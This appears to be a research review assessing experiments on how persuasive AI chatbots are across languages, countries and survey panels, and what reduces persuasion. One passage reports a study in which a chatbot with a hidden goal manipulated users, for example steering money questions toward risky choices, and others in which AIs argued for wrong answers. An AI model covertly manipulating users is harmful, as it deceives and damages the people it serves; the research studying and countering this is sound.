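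Another problem with the Italian study is that Carrillo and colleagues asked people how strongly they held their original position only after each conversation, never before the first one. If the first conversation weakened everyone's conviction by 10 points and the later ones had no effect, the four ratings would look as stable as if the AI had never influenced anyone. The design therefore can't support the claim in the paper's title that AI persuades only susceptible people.

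Participants also said how much each conversation had changed their views, and those who trusted AI more reported more change. Carrillo and colleagues sensibly interpret these answers as reports of feeling influenced, which may not match any real change of opinion.

The format probably also encouraged the Italian participants to resist. They began each conversation by writing at least 50 words defending their position, and in the first three rounds the website offered them ready-made challenges, such as asking the AI whether it was sure. If arguing back strengthens people's opinions, as Tomaino's experiments suggest, this could have reduced the AI's influence. The people who stayed may also have been unusual, since the researchers invited a representative sample of 2,545 adults but only 814 completed all four conversations.

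The Hebrew study provides better evidence of persuasion, although not in its headline figures. Participants answered five yes-or-no questions, such as whether Israel should tax foods high in saturated fat. They then either discussed the questions on the messaging app Telegram or read a paragraph about each. They knew whether their partner was a person or a bot. People changed 19.2 per cent of their answers after talking with the bot and 23.6 per cent after talking with a human. After reading paragraphs, they changed 18.4 and 21.2 per cent, respectively.

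Havin and Kleinman conclude that every condition changed opinions, because the confidence intervals for the share of answers that changed exclude zero. This is weak evidence, since that share can't fall below zero and some people will switch from yes to no without hearing any argument. The share also counts people who moved away from their partner's view.

However, the researchers gave the bot randomly chosen opinions, so whether it agreed with a participant was random. Participants tended to change their answers after an initial disagreement and keep them after an initial agreement, especially in live conversations. This difference is evidence of persuasion, because participants who were merely inconsistent would have changed their answers as often after agreement as after disagreement. To measure the effect, the researchers could compare the final answers of people whose bot argued for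 yes with those of people whose bot argued for no, much as Lin and colleagues did in the election experiments.

The Hebrew experiment found little difference between live chat and written paragraphs, but it was too small to rule out the advantage for conversation that Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain. In the British results, conversations were 41 per cent more persuasive than written messages with GPT-4o and 52 per cent more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Each group in the Hebrew experiment gave 250 answers, so the difference of 0.8 percentage points between the bot's two formats has a margin of error of about 7 points in either direction, and more after accounting for each person giving five answers. If the bot's paragraphs caused half of the changes in that group, a 50 per cent stronger effect in live chat would add only about 5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

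The comparison between the bot and human partners is similarly uncertain. The small difference in the Hebrew results is consistent with Hölbling and colleagues' finding that AI and humans are about equally persuasive on average across English-language studies. But the researchers told the bot to be assertive and use examples, while the live human partners had no instructions to persuade. The bot also ran on a 2023 model, and newer models have beaten elite debaters in English.

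*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested persuasion in Japanese with more than one AI in the conversation. Researchers in Japan recruited 480 people through the crowdsourcing platform CrowdWorks and randomly assigned them to four versions of a conversation about eating habits. An AI tried to persuade the participant while a second AI, called Yuu, joined in. The experiment can show which version worked best, but not how much any version influenced people compared with no persuasion, because every participant talked to an AI persuader.

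### Whether the model has as many facts to offer

If AI persuades mainly through facts, a model that can offer fewer facts in a language should persuade less in it. In the largest British study, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. When Hackenburg and colleagues later limited the AI to shorter, slower messages, its effect fell by about 0.17 points for each claim lost. At those rates, a model that made ten fewer claims in Hindi than in English would move people roughly 2 to 3 points less. This assumes that claims cause persuasion to the same degree in both languages, which nobody has tested.

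British participants could barely tell which of the AI's claims were false, so a model that invents facts in Hindi might persuade people about as well as one that reports real facts in English, but leave them worse informed. According to LSE's summary of the British research, *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, the AI's arguments tended to become less accurate as they became denser with information. A model that knows less in a given language might start inventing facts sooner when asked for more of them.

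Models have less knowledge in some languages, or at least are worse at using it. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, compiled the scores of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 29 languages. Average accuracy was 64.6 per cent for the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 per cent for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 per cent for the five African languages on the test. Daepp and Slaughter note that models have improved since they collected their data on chatbot use in 2024, particularly in languages other than English, so the gaps are probably smaller for the best current models. The test also doesn't cover local politics, so a model that answers science questions well in Swahili could still have little knowledge of a Kenyan county's budget.

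The gap can depend more on the model than on the language. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) cites OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which scored 85.5 per cent on a knowledge test in English and 84 per cent in Spanish. It also cites a Spanish vocabulary test in which a small Llama 2 model from Meta correctly defined 42 of 100 words and used only 3 of 100 correctly in context. Both models are now old, but the contrast still matters for persuasion because a campaign with little money might run a small model on its own computers. A Spanish speaker would then get much worse arguments from it than from the leading models of the same period.

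Awkward wording might make a message less persuasive even when its facts are right, because it could make the message harder to follow or its source seem foreign or careless. To avoid this, Havin and Kleinman had a second model rewrite each of the bot's live messages to be shorter and closer to the participant's own style. Their results therefore apply to a bot that writes more natural Hebrew than a basic chatbot might.

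The Chinese study is one of the few persuasion experiments in another language to measure factual quality. Xi and colleagues traced 88 per cent of the factual claims they checked to credible sources. In the large British study, a fact-checking model rated about four fifths of the AI's claims accurate, so DeepSeek's Chinese claims don't look obviously worse. But a claim can have a credible source and still be misleading, and sources are easier to find on a well-documented subject like the safety of genetically modified food. Xi and colleagues also checked only a sample of conversations and couldn't rule out errors in the rest.

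Factual quality is difficult to compare across languages because researchers usually rely on another AI to check the facts, and that AI may also be less reliable in some languages. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) illustrates the problem. It used an AI judge to compare persuasive wording in 16 languages, and found that models wrote differently for men and women in most of them. The researchers then translated the texts into English and ran the judge again. The measured gap between texts for men and texts for women changed by only 2 to 14 per cent for most languages, but by more for a few, including Vietnamese. A study that found fewer facts in Vietnamese than in English would therefore need to show that the checker hadn't missed some. Human fact-checkers who speak the language could settle this on a sample of conversations.

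### A charity appeal in English and Spanish

Biswas and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model's weakness in a language makes its writing less persuasive. They used a small version of Llama 3.1, which followed instructions substantially better in English than in Spanish. The model also did better in English on a persuasion test, but it did equally well in both languages on paraphrasing.

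In the first experiment, 32 bilingual professionals from Prolific used the model to write appeals in English and Spanish for the conservation charity WWF. Other writers worked without AI, and the model generated some appeals alone. In the second experiment, 720 native English or Spanish speakers each read one text in their native language and divided £1.50 between themselves and WWF.

Participants gave 72 pence on average, and average donations didn't differ detectably between the types of appeal in either language. This is poor evidence that the model's weaker Spanish did no harm, because the texts seem to have had little influence on how much people gave. In English, none of the new appeals raised donations above the level for WWF's own mission statement. If a good appeal doesn't raise donations, donations can't show how much less persuasive a clumsy one is. The Spanish part of the experiment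 had no mission statement for comparison. With 80 people per group, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of 15 pence, a fifth of the average donation.

Donations were more closely related to who readers thought had written the appeal, at least among Spanish-speaking women. Those who thought an AI had written it gave 73 pence on average, compared with 94 pence among those who thought a person had, and were almost four times as likely to give nothing. The difference was small among Spanish-speaking men, and English speakers showed none.

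These results don't establish that Spanish speakers dislike AI appeals, because participants couldn't reliably tell who had written the texts and the researchers didn't randomly assign their beliefs about authorship. Someone who disliked the appeal, or had already decided to keep the money, may have been readier to suspect a machine. The pattern also appeared in only one of four groups, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. All the donors lived in the United States, so the results are weak evidence about people in Mexico or Spain. Biswas and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the two language groups differed. Randomly labelling the same Spanish appeal as the work of a person or an AI would be a much better test.

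In the first experiment, writers who had already used the AI in Spanish asked it to draft text 10 times when they switched to English, compared with 28 times among those who started in English. Both groups used the same English model. With 16 writers in each group, the estimate is rough, but it suggests that a poor experience with AI in one language can put people off using it in another.

### The language people choose

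People who can't get good answers in their own language may switch to English, in which case an experiment in their first language won't match how they normally use AI. Daepp and Slaughter studied this using 686,722 conversations between Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories from April to September 2024. They sampled at most 250 users per country so that large countries wouldn't dominate, and excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations.

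The share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population who knew English in Europe and the Americas, but larger in Asia, Oceania and Africa. How often a language was used also varied with how well models performed in it. Languages in which models scored below about 65 per cent on MMLU-ProX generally appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. These included Arabic, despite its hundreds of millions of speakers. Above that level, usage rose with the score. African languages were almost absent.

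Poor model quality is a plausible reason for the switch to English, but the data can't prove it. People who used a chatbot regularly in 2024 were probably better educated than their neighbours, so they were more likely to know English. Schoolwork was also the most common use in most countries, particularly poorer ones. Many African and South Asian schools teach in English, and their pupils would have reason to ask for help in English even if the chatbot wrote perfect Hausa or Bengali. Languages with more text online also tend to have both better models and more internet users.

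Researchers have to decide which language to test. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's chatbot users write in English, and the AI shifts their views by 8 points. The rest write in a local language, and it shifts theirs by 5. The average effect among users is 6.8 points. An experiment entirely in the local language would find an effect of 5 points if people who usually write in English responded to it as the others do. One entirely in English would find 8 and exclude people who can't write English. The best design would be to let participants choose their language, as they do at home, and to report the results for each language separately.

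The published materials for the Indian experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are in English. If Indians who used chatbots in 2024 favoured English as much as other Asian users did, an English-speaking sample may represent them better than it represents Indians as a whole.

A political campaign would presumably approach voters in the language they speak, including voters who would never open a chatbot themselves. Experiments in the local language are therefore the relevant ones for a campaign, even where most existing chatbot users write in English. The campaign's chatbot would depend on the model's abilities in that language, unless the campaign supplied the facts itself.

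Language may also affect how many people use AI. Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate that adoption in countries where people mainly speak poorly supported languages is 20 per cent lower than their wealth, demographics and internet access would predict. If so, fewer people in those countries would encounter an AI's arguments, however persuasive.

### Languages and regions without a test

No published experiment seems to measure how far a chatbot moves political opinion in Hindi, Arabic, Portuguese or French compared with a group that hears no arguments or opposing ones. The earlier research on humanlike AI included Brazil and Egypt, but it measured trust and engagement rather than persuasion. The only evidence in Spanish here comes from written appeals to donors living in the United States.

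The gap in German-language evidence is surprising, given how much research Germany produces. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger ran chatbot experiments in German, but many of their scales measure how people see the chatbot, such as whether it seems credible or trustworthy. Walter (2025) did test persuasion in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, which the German institute ZEW also published, but he recruited 1,649 Americans for the study.

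The largest gap in the evidence is in Africa. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) reports that short conversations with an AI were followed by greater support for refugees among 554 people in Britain, and that the researchers repeated the experiment with 250 people in Kenya. The British experiment compared ratings before and after the conversation, so repeating it in Kenya has the same weakness as the Chinese food study. English is also an official language in Kenya, so the conversations there may not have been in Swahili. Researchers have tried vaccine chatbots in parts of Africa and Asia, but giving advice about a vaccine is different from arguing about a party or a policy.

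Political persuasion by chatbot would fit most easily into existing habits in some of the places where it hasn't been tested. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that campaigns in India and Brazil already rely heavily on messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Voters there could talk with a campaign's AI without visiting a new website or learning a new tool, and it would probably write to many of them in Hindi or Portuguese.

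## Whether heavy AI users are easier or harder to persuade

A voter who hears from a campaign's AI on WhatsApp may never have talked to a chatbot before. Few such voters take part in persuasion experiments, because most members of survey panels seem to use AI every week. If experience with chatbots changes how people respond to an AI's arguments, the persuasive effects measured in panels will be larger or smaller than the effects on people with less experience.

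### How much AI panel members use

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans on Prolific for an experiment on manipulative chatbots, reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. More than half of the 488 participants used AI daily or almost daily, and nearly 30 per cent used it one to three times a week. Only 0.6 per cent, or about three people, never used it. The sample probably exaggerates how much Prolific's members use AI, because the researchers sought people interested in asking an AI for advice.

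*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used a less selected sample. It surveyed 2,500 Prolific members in Britain, the United States and Canada without screening them for AI use, and later asked 500 of them how often they used ChatGPT. Of these, 63 per cent used it at least weekly and 32 per cent at least daily. The question covered only ChatGPT, so the share who used any chatbot at least weekly must be at least as high.

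The general public uses AI less than Prolific members do. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey from the same year in which about half of American adults said they used AI chatbots. At most about half can therefore be weekly users, whereas 63 per cent of the Prolific members surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, not counting other chatbots. The comparison is rough because Pew surveyed Americans and 71 per cent of the 2,500 Prolific members lived in Britain. The AI Security Institute's survey around the 2024 election implies that about two fifths of eligible British voters used chatbots then, but that share has probably grown.

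The skew also seems to vary between countries. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a sample of 331 German citizens on Prolific, of whom 49 per cent used chatbots at least weekly and 26 per cent had little or no experience of them. Even the inexperienced participants may have differed from other Germans who avoid chatbots. The sample's median age was 30, and 88 per cent of participants had used Wahl-O-Mat, a website that matches voters with parties, compared with an estimated 37 per cent of eligible voters.

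Three people who never use AI are too few to show how persuadable non-users are. In earlier research using the same measure as Smith and colleagues, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points out of 100. With that much variation, if two of the three talked to a persuasive AI and one to a neutral one, the estimated effect on non-users would have a margin of error of more than 50 points in either direction. Reweighting the sample to match the Pew figure would make this problem worse, because those three people would receive about half of the total weight.

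The possible error from testing only chatbot users still has limits. If half the population doesn't use chatbots, the average effect across the population would be half the effect measured in users if non-users weren't persuaded at all, and one and a half times that effect if they were persuaded twice as much as users.

More than a third of the members Sehgal and colleagues asked used ChatGPT less than weekly, so occasional users are easier to study. But comparing effects between groups takes many more participants than measuring an average effect. Detecting a 5-point difference between the effects on two equal halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 5 points. If only one participant in ten rarely uses AI, it takes about eleven times as many. Most persuasion experiments are too small for this, but one the size of the largest British study,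 which had 42,357 participants, would be large enough. Even if only 5 per cent of them had rarely used AI, there would be more than 2,000 such people.

### Ten questions with the same persuader

People can become harder for an AI to persuade within a single session. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 888 people on Prolific took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, with a reward for correct answers. Some took it alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who was paid for succeeding. The researchers chose at random whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help.

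On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human's. They then followed Claude's advice about one point less often with each question, while the human persuaders did as well at the end as at the beginning, so Claude's lead was about 4 points by the tenth question. In a second experiment, DeepSeek's model started about 7 points above the same human persuaders but lost 0.8 points per question, which erased its lead.

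Fatigue could explain some of this decline, but probably not why it was steeper for bad advice than for good. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, so Claude's partners had more reason to stop reading. People who stop reading fall back on their own answers, which were right 70 per cent of the time among those who took the quiz alone. Claude raised that figure by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one, so tired readers should have drifted away from its good advice almost as fast as from its bad advice. Instead, people followed its bad advice 1.6 points less often with each successive question and its good advice only 0.5 points less often, and the smaller decline could be due to chance.

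The novelty explanation has the same problem. If Claude's fluent, confident style impressed people at first and they then got used to it, its good advice should have become less persuasive too.

The pattern fits learning better. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After that, they followed Claude's advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for other quiz takers. With human persuaders, the figures were 59.1 and 60.0 per cent, which suggests that the gap wasn't simply due to more knowledgeable people resisting any persuader. Quiz takers seem to have become more doubtful of an AI after one bad argument, but not of a human partner. This analysis was exploratory. Liu, Salvi and colleagues also suggest that the models' repetitive phrasing may have made their tactics easier to notice.

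This quiz is weak evidence about the effects of using chatbots for years, because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually tries to be right. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheet formulas every day mostly gets answers that work, and may learn to trust it. People also have fewer chances to notice an AI's errors in political arguments than in a quiz, since British participants could barely tell which of its claims were inaccurate.

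In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants' average trust in the researchers' chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the first four weeks of ordinary use, before the main attempt at persuasion began. There was no comparison group, and the researchers paid people to complete tasks with the chatbot, so the rise may not reflect what happens when people choose a chatbot for themselves.

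*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that participants felt slightly more influenced by AI messages they saw later in a session than by earlier ones. Self-reported influence is weaker evidence than quiz answers with money at stake, but the result suggests that repeated exposure alone doesn't make people resist. What people learn about the AI's reliability may matter more than how often they have used it.

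Liu, Salvi and colleagues did not test whether familiarity with AI made quiz takers easier or harder to persuade, and they list it as a question for future research.

### Use, knowledge and trust

Frequent AI users may know more about AI's faults than other people and also like it more, which could affect persuasion in opposite ways. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people who used AI at least weekly rated their conversations in the experiment 0.43 standard deviations more useful and 0.49 more enjoyable than less frequent users did. Enjoying a conversation might keep people reading, but it doesn't show that they were persuaded.

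Direct tests of whether AI use affects persuasion have found little. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, regular chatbot users were not detectably more persuaded than others in Canada or Poland. Velez and colleagues planned a similar comparison in advance. Their chatbot quietly argued against participants' views on universal basic income over eight weeks. Its effect was larger among the people who had used it most beforehand, though they would also have given it more chances to argue. The effect was also larger among people who had reported moderate AI use before the study. Neither theory predicts this, since each expects the largest effect among either the lightest or the heaviest users. Most of the differences between groups could have been chance.

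Findings on AI literacy, or knowledge of AI, differ depending on how researchers measure it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who rated their own literacy higher relied more on the AI, though they didn't shift further in confidence. The paper also notes that in research using objective tests, people with lower literacy were more receptive to AI. One explanation it offers is that self-ratings partly measure confidence. If so, relying on self-ratings could make knowledge appear to increase people's susceptibility to AI when it actually reduces it. The heavy AI users in Smith and colleagues' sample rated their own literacy at 4.1 out of 5 on average, but it's unclear how they would have scored on a test.

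Teaching people about AI can make them harder to persuade, though perhaps not by making them more knowledgeable. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model going through training. The exercise raised their AI literacy and reduced persuasion, but neither their literacy scores nor their trust in AI, which hardly changed, accounted for the reduction. The exercise might have worked by making people more alert during the conversation that followed, and a literacy scale wouldn't measure alertness.

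The evidence that trust makes people easier to persuade is mostly correlational. Among the Italians in the Talk2AI project, trust in language models best predicted how much people said the AI had changed their views. But people with more trust also found the AI more humanlike, so a general tendency to rate AI highly could explain both results. Carrillo and colleagues asked about trust before each weekly conversation, so later answers could also reflect earlier conversations. The researchers highlight age and openness, rather than trust, as predictors of how strongly people held their original position.

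*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites two earlier studies for the finding that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it. In one, by Lin and colleagues, Canadians who trusted AI more tended to be persuaded more. In the eight-week field experiment, people who trusted the chatbot beforehand also moved further towards its side, by 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021 for those who didn't. The published p-value implies that the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.13, so trust might have multiplied the small average effect of 0.034, slightly reduced it or made no difference.

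Even a precisely measured correlation wouldn't show that trusting AI makes people easier to persuade, because people who are generally open to others' views may both trust AI and change their minds more easily. To test whether it does, researchers have to randomly vary how much people trust AI and see whether persuasion changes too.

### Whether distrust protects

Saying that an AI comes from a rival country can lower trust in it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, introduced a chatbot to 403 Americans as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o. Participants debated either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid, and the AI always argued against their opening position.

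The Chinese label lowered people's ratings of how sincere and well-meaning the AI was by 0.26 standard deviations. It didn't change how competent they thought the AI was, or how objective they judged it after the conversation. Participants moved about 10 points towards the AI's side on average, and the label had no detectable effect on this shift. It also made little difference to how often they argued back or how many points they conceded.

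This result is weaker evidence than it first appears that distrust doesn't protect people from persuasion. The label lowered only one kind of trust, and only slightly. If a drop of one standard deviation in that trust reduced movement by 4 points, the label would have reduced it by only about 1 point. Judging from the variation in their published results, the researchers could rule out only differences larger than about 5 points, which is half the average movement. The label had at least registered with the people they analyzed, because they excluded 40 who couldn't recall the AI's name or nationality.

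Correlations within the four groups suggest that the kind of trust matters. In three groups, people who thought the AI was objective changed their views more, but they were asked about this after the debate and may have thought it objective because it had convinced them. Among people who debated surveillance with the "Chinese" AI, those who trusted its competence changed their views more, while those who trusted its intentions changed them less. This last pattern could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 100 people.

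Warnings of political bias had a much clearer effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans on Prolific talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. A stronger warning added true statements about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was more likely to oppose.

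Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 with the stronger warning, a 28 per cent smaller drop (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40). The milder warning made the drop 23 per cent smaller. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34 per cent without a warning and 22 per cent with the stronger one. People who read the stronger warning also wrote and argued more, which fits Tomaino's idea that people strengthen their own opinions by arguing back.

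A fourth group read a warning that AI systems may show bias despite their makers' efforts to prevent it. The warning didn't specify the direction of the bias and had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand, however, found that a general warning roughly halved the change in attitudes in two experiments on political attitudes with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants were told that people can prompt an AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may emphasise one side of an issue. Adding which side the AI would take made no detectable difference.

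One general warning described bias as a fault that engineers were trying to correct, while the other described an AI that might be trying to change the reader's mind. The subjects also differed, as Orchinik and Rand used contested political questions and DiGiuseppe and Robison used questions on which economists largely agree. Testing both warnings on the same subject would show which difference matters.

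The reductions may understate how well the warnings protected people. The researchers calculated the reductions as a share of the total change between the first and final answers, and some of that change would probably have happened without any persuasion. If the warnings had no effect on that part, they removed a larger share of the change that persuasion caused.

Smith and colleagues warned people during the conversation rather than before it. Their chatbot had a harmful hidden goal. For example, when someone asked about managing money, it might try to steer them towards risky choices. About half of the participants saw labels on its messages naming the kind of pressure it was using, and could open an explanation. Their beliefs shifted 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people who saw no labels. The labels came from the chatbot's record of its plans, so they were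 more reliable than any a user could get in ordinary life.

| Experiment | What participants learned | Effect on trust | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst | The AI was Chinese | Less belief in its good intentions, same belief in its competence | No detectable change |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI leaned towards the opposing party (stronger version) | General trust in chatbots 0.10 standard deviations lower | 28 per cent less |
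| Orchinik and Rand | An AI can have instructions to persuade | No detectable change in general trust | 48 per cent less |
| Smith and colleagues | The AI was using particular kinds of pressure | This AI seemed less reliable and less ethical | 78 per cent less |

The percentages aren't comparable with one another because the conversations and outcomes differed so much. But people can clearly resist persuasion without losing general trust in AI, and losing trust doesn't always make them resist. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also found that chatbots that took positions at odds with their supposed party reduced polarisation, even though people trusted AI less after talking to them than after talking to a chatbot from their own side that agreed with them.

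People seem to resist when they believe the particular AI they are talking to is one-sided or working against them. The Chinese label apparently didn't create that belief, since participants judged the "Chinese" AI about as objective as the "American" one. A survey question about trust in AI generally may therefore be a poor way to identify who is easy to persuade. It may also be a poor way to identify who benefits from a warning, because DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that prior trust in AI changed how well their warnings worked.

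The warnings also provide indirect evidence about heavy users. They greatly reduced persuasion in a sample where more than half of the people used AI daily or almost daily. A short warning would have added little if daily use had already taught people to watch for one-sided arguments, so heavy use evidently doesn't give people all the protection that a warning does. It may still give them some, but comparing warned with unwarned panel members can't show how either group would compare with people who rarely use AI.

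### Countries where people trust AI more

If trust makes individuals easier to persuade, AI should be more persuasive in countries where trust is high. If experience makes them harder to persuade, AI should be less persuasive where more people use it every day. In a country with both high trust and heavy use, these effects would partly cancel out, and an average could hide both.

The experiments on warnings suggest a different prediction. If people resist mainly when they suspect an AI of taking sides, their general trust in AI should matter less than whether they think it is politically neutral. People in a country could have high trust in AI as a technology and still resist its arguments during an election, if one party had spent months telling its supporters that chatbots favoured the other. The results for the Chinese label don't show how people elsewhere would respond to a foreign AI,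 since all the participants were Americans. Indians or Brazilians might respond differently to an American chatbot that argued about their elections.

Only the three countries in the election experiments have comparable figures for both trust and persuasion. Their figures don't fit the first prediction, because the Canadian sample trusted AI least but was persuaded much more than the American one.

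Trust could still matter within each country. Suppose every extra 10 points of trust made a person move 1 point further. The 16-point difference in trust between Poland and Canada would then add only 1.6 points to the Polish effect, which is smaller than the uncertainty in that comparison (about 4 points either way). The 12-point difference between the United States and Canada would add 1.2 points to the American effect, which other differences between the experiments could easily outweigh.

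The trust figures also describe panel members rather than whole countries. If online panels in every country attract people who like technology, trust could be similar on two panels even where the wider publics differ sharply. National surveys of trust would help, although differences in how people answer survey questions could distort comparisons between countries. The study in the United States, Britain and India can't settle the question because its published results don't give the AI's effect in each country.

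Researchers could test this better by measuring trust and AI use before the conversation and estimating how each relates to persuasion within each country. They could also give a random half of each sample the same warning that an AI may argue for one side. If people in a high-trust country changed their views more than people elsewhere without the warning, but about as much with it, a lack of suspicion would be a likely reason for the difference. If the gap remained, more likely explanations would be the issues discussed, the model's arguments or how researchers recruited participants.

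## Survey experience, attention and answers written by AI

Members of survey panels take far more surveys than other people, which probably makes the measured effect of AI persuasion smaller. Researchers also pay them to concentrate, which probably makes it larger. Some members have a chatbot write some of their answers, which can change the measured effect in either direction.

### The same people, again and again

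Sehgal and colleagues matched the Prolific records of 408 members with those members' ChatGPT histories. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, including some studies that people started and then abandoned. That is an average of about 1,750 per person, or at least 45 a month. The 408 were more experienced than most members, because the researchers invited only weekly ChatGPT users who had already completed more than ten studies. But even a tenth of that average would be more surveys than most people ever take.

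Taking part in one experiment can change how people respond to the next. In 2015, Jesse Chandler and colleagues reported that effects were clearly smaller when people did the same 12 experimental tasks a second time, days or weeks later, especially if the researchers had moved them to a different condition. Someone who has seen both versions of a question can work out what the researchers are comparing, or may remember their earlier answer.

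The problem is probably milder for AI persuasion, because a returning participant usually discusses a new issue and so hears new arguments. But they still know from earlier studies that the chatbot may take a side and that the opening question will be asked again, which could make them wary. In the ten-question quiz by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, people followed Claude's advice less as the session went on.

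British researchers have little choice but to reuse participants. Sehgal and colleagues put Prolific's active British pool at 53,504 in 2026. The largest British study used 42,357 accounts, almost four fifths of that number. A later pair of experiments on petitions and donations recruited 14,779 British adults from Prolific. If the pool's membership had stayed the same, at least 3,600 people would have taken part in both projects. Members come and go, so the true overlap could be smaller or larger.

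Hackenburg and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific from October 2025 to May 2026 to compare AI with expert persuaders. They opened the study for four hours at a time so that human persuaders and participants could meet online, and paid participants about £12 an hour. In the three attitude experiments, people could return for several sessions, with a different issue each time within an experiment, and most had more than one conversation. An earlier tournament to find the best lay persuaders included another 9,475 conversations with a separate group of 2,634 people.

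AI's lead over human persuaders held in participants' first sessions, but a stable lead doesn't show that the AI's own effect is stable. The main statistical model adjusts for how many conversations a person has already had, but only by shifting everyone's expected final rating by the same amount. To test whether AI persuades experienced participants less than new ones, the model would have to let the AI's effect change from one conversation to the next. If the effect fell by a tenth with each conversation, for example, a first-time effect of 14 points would average 12 over four.

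Letting participants choose whether to return could also raise the average measured effect. People who enjoy a conversation with a persuader may come back more often, and if they are also easier to persuade, an analysis that counts every conversation gives them extra weight.

Survey researchers call people who treat surveys as a regular source of income "professional respondents". Many are honest and simply quick, but others lie to get into studies. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman of the recruitment company CloudResearch describes online groups that trade tips on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts that offer Mechanical Turk worker numbers for sale. He found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little or no English. An AI's arguments can't persuade people who don't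 understand them, so these participants reduce the measured effect.

None of the AI persuasion experiments discussed so far seems to have reported its effect separately for new and experienced survey-takers. Doing so wouldn't be difficult, since Prolific records how many approved submissions each member has.

### Paid attention

A participant who skims an AI's messages takes in fewer of its arguments. Panels discourage skimming by linking pay to careful work, and many researchers admit only people whose past work was usually approved. If careful readers therefore make up a larger share of a panel than of the public, the average effect measured on the panel will be higher than the effect on the public.

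Panel members seem unusually attentive. According to *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, participants from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had read than participants from Mechanical Turk, the survey company Qualtrics or a pool of undergraduates.

The approval rate is a weak filter. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues studied, researchers approved 99.7 per cent of submissions made without AI help. A member with 1,750 submissions could have 35 rejections and still meet the common requirement of 98 per cent. Attention checks also exclude few people on Prolific. In the petition experiments, fewer than 1 per cent of participants failed them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, the researchers dropped 39 of 313 people for failing attention checks or exceeding limits on the interaction. Most selection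 for attentiveness therefore probably happens earlier, when people decide to join a panel and keep taking surveys.

The design of a conversation study adds to the pressure to stay engaged. In the expert-persuader experiments, participants had to pass an engagement test marked by GPT-4 and send at least two messages. The conversation ended if either side was silent for four minutes. Between 3.5 and 5 per cent of people dropped out after being matched with a persuader. A voter reading a campaign's messages outside a study can stop at any point, and nobody will ask for a final rating.

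Attention could also reduce persuasion, since careful readers are more likely to notice a weak argument and argue back. But British participants could barely tell which of the AI's claims were false, so careful reading probably gave them little protection. On balance, paying people for their attention probably raises the measured effect, though no AI persuasion experiment seems to have varied it at random.

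### Wanting to please the researchers

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Comparing them with the neutral group can't remove this effect, because people who chatted about something unrelated don't know which way the researchers expect their opinions to shift.

In 2019, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson ran the best-known test of whether participants give the answers they think researchers want. They repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. This didn't change the treatment effects, and even paying people to answer as expected didn't consistently make the effects larger. But those experiments mostly used short texts, and few people who read a single version of a text can tell which answer would confirm the hypothesis, while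 people who rate the same statement before and after an argument can easily tell.

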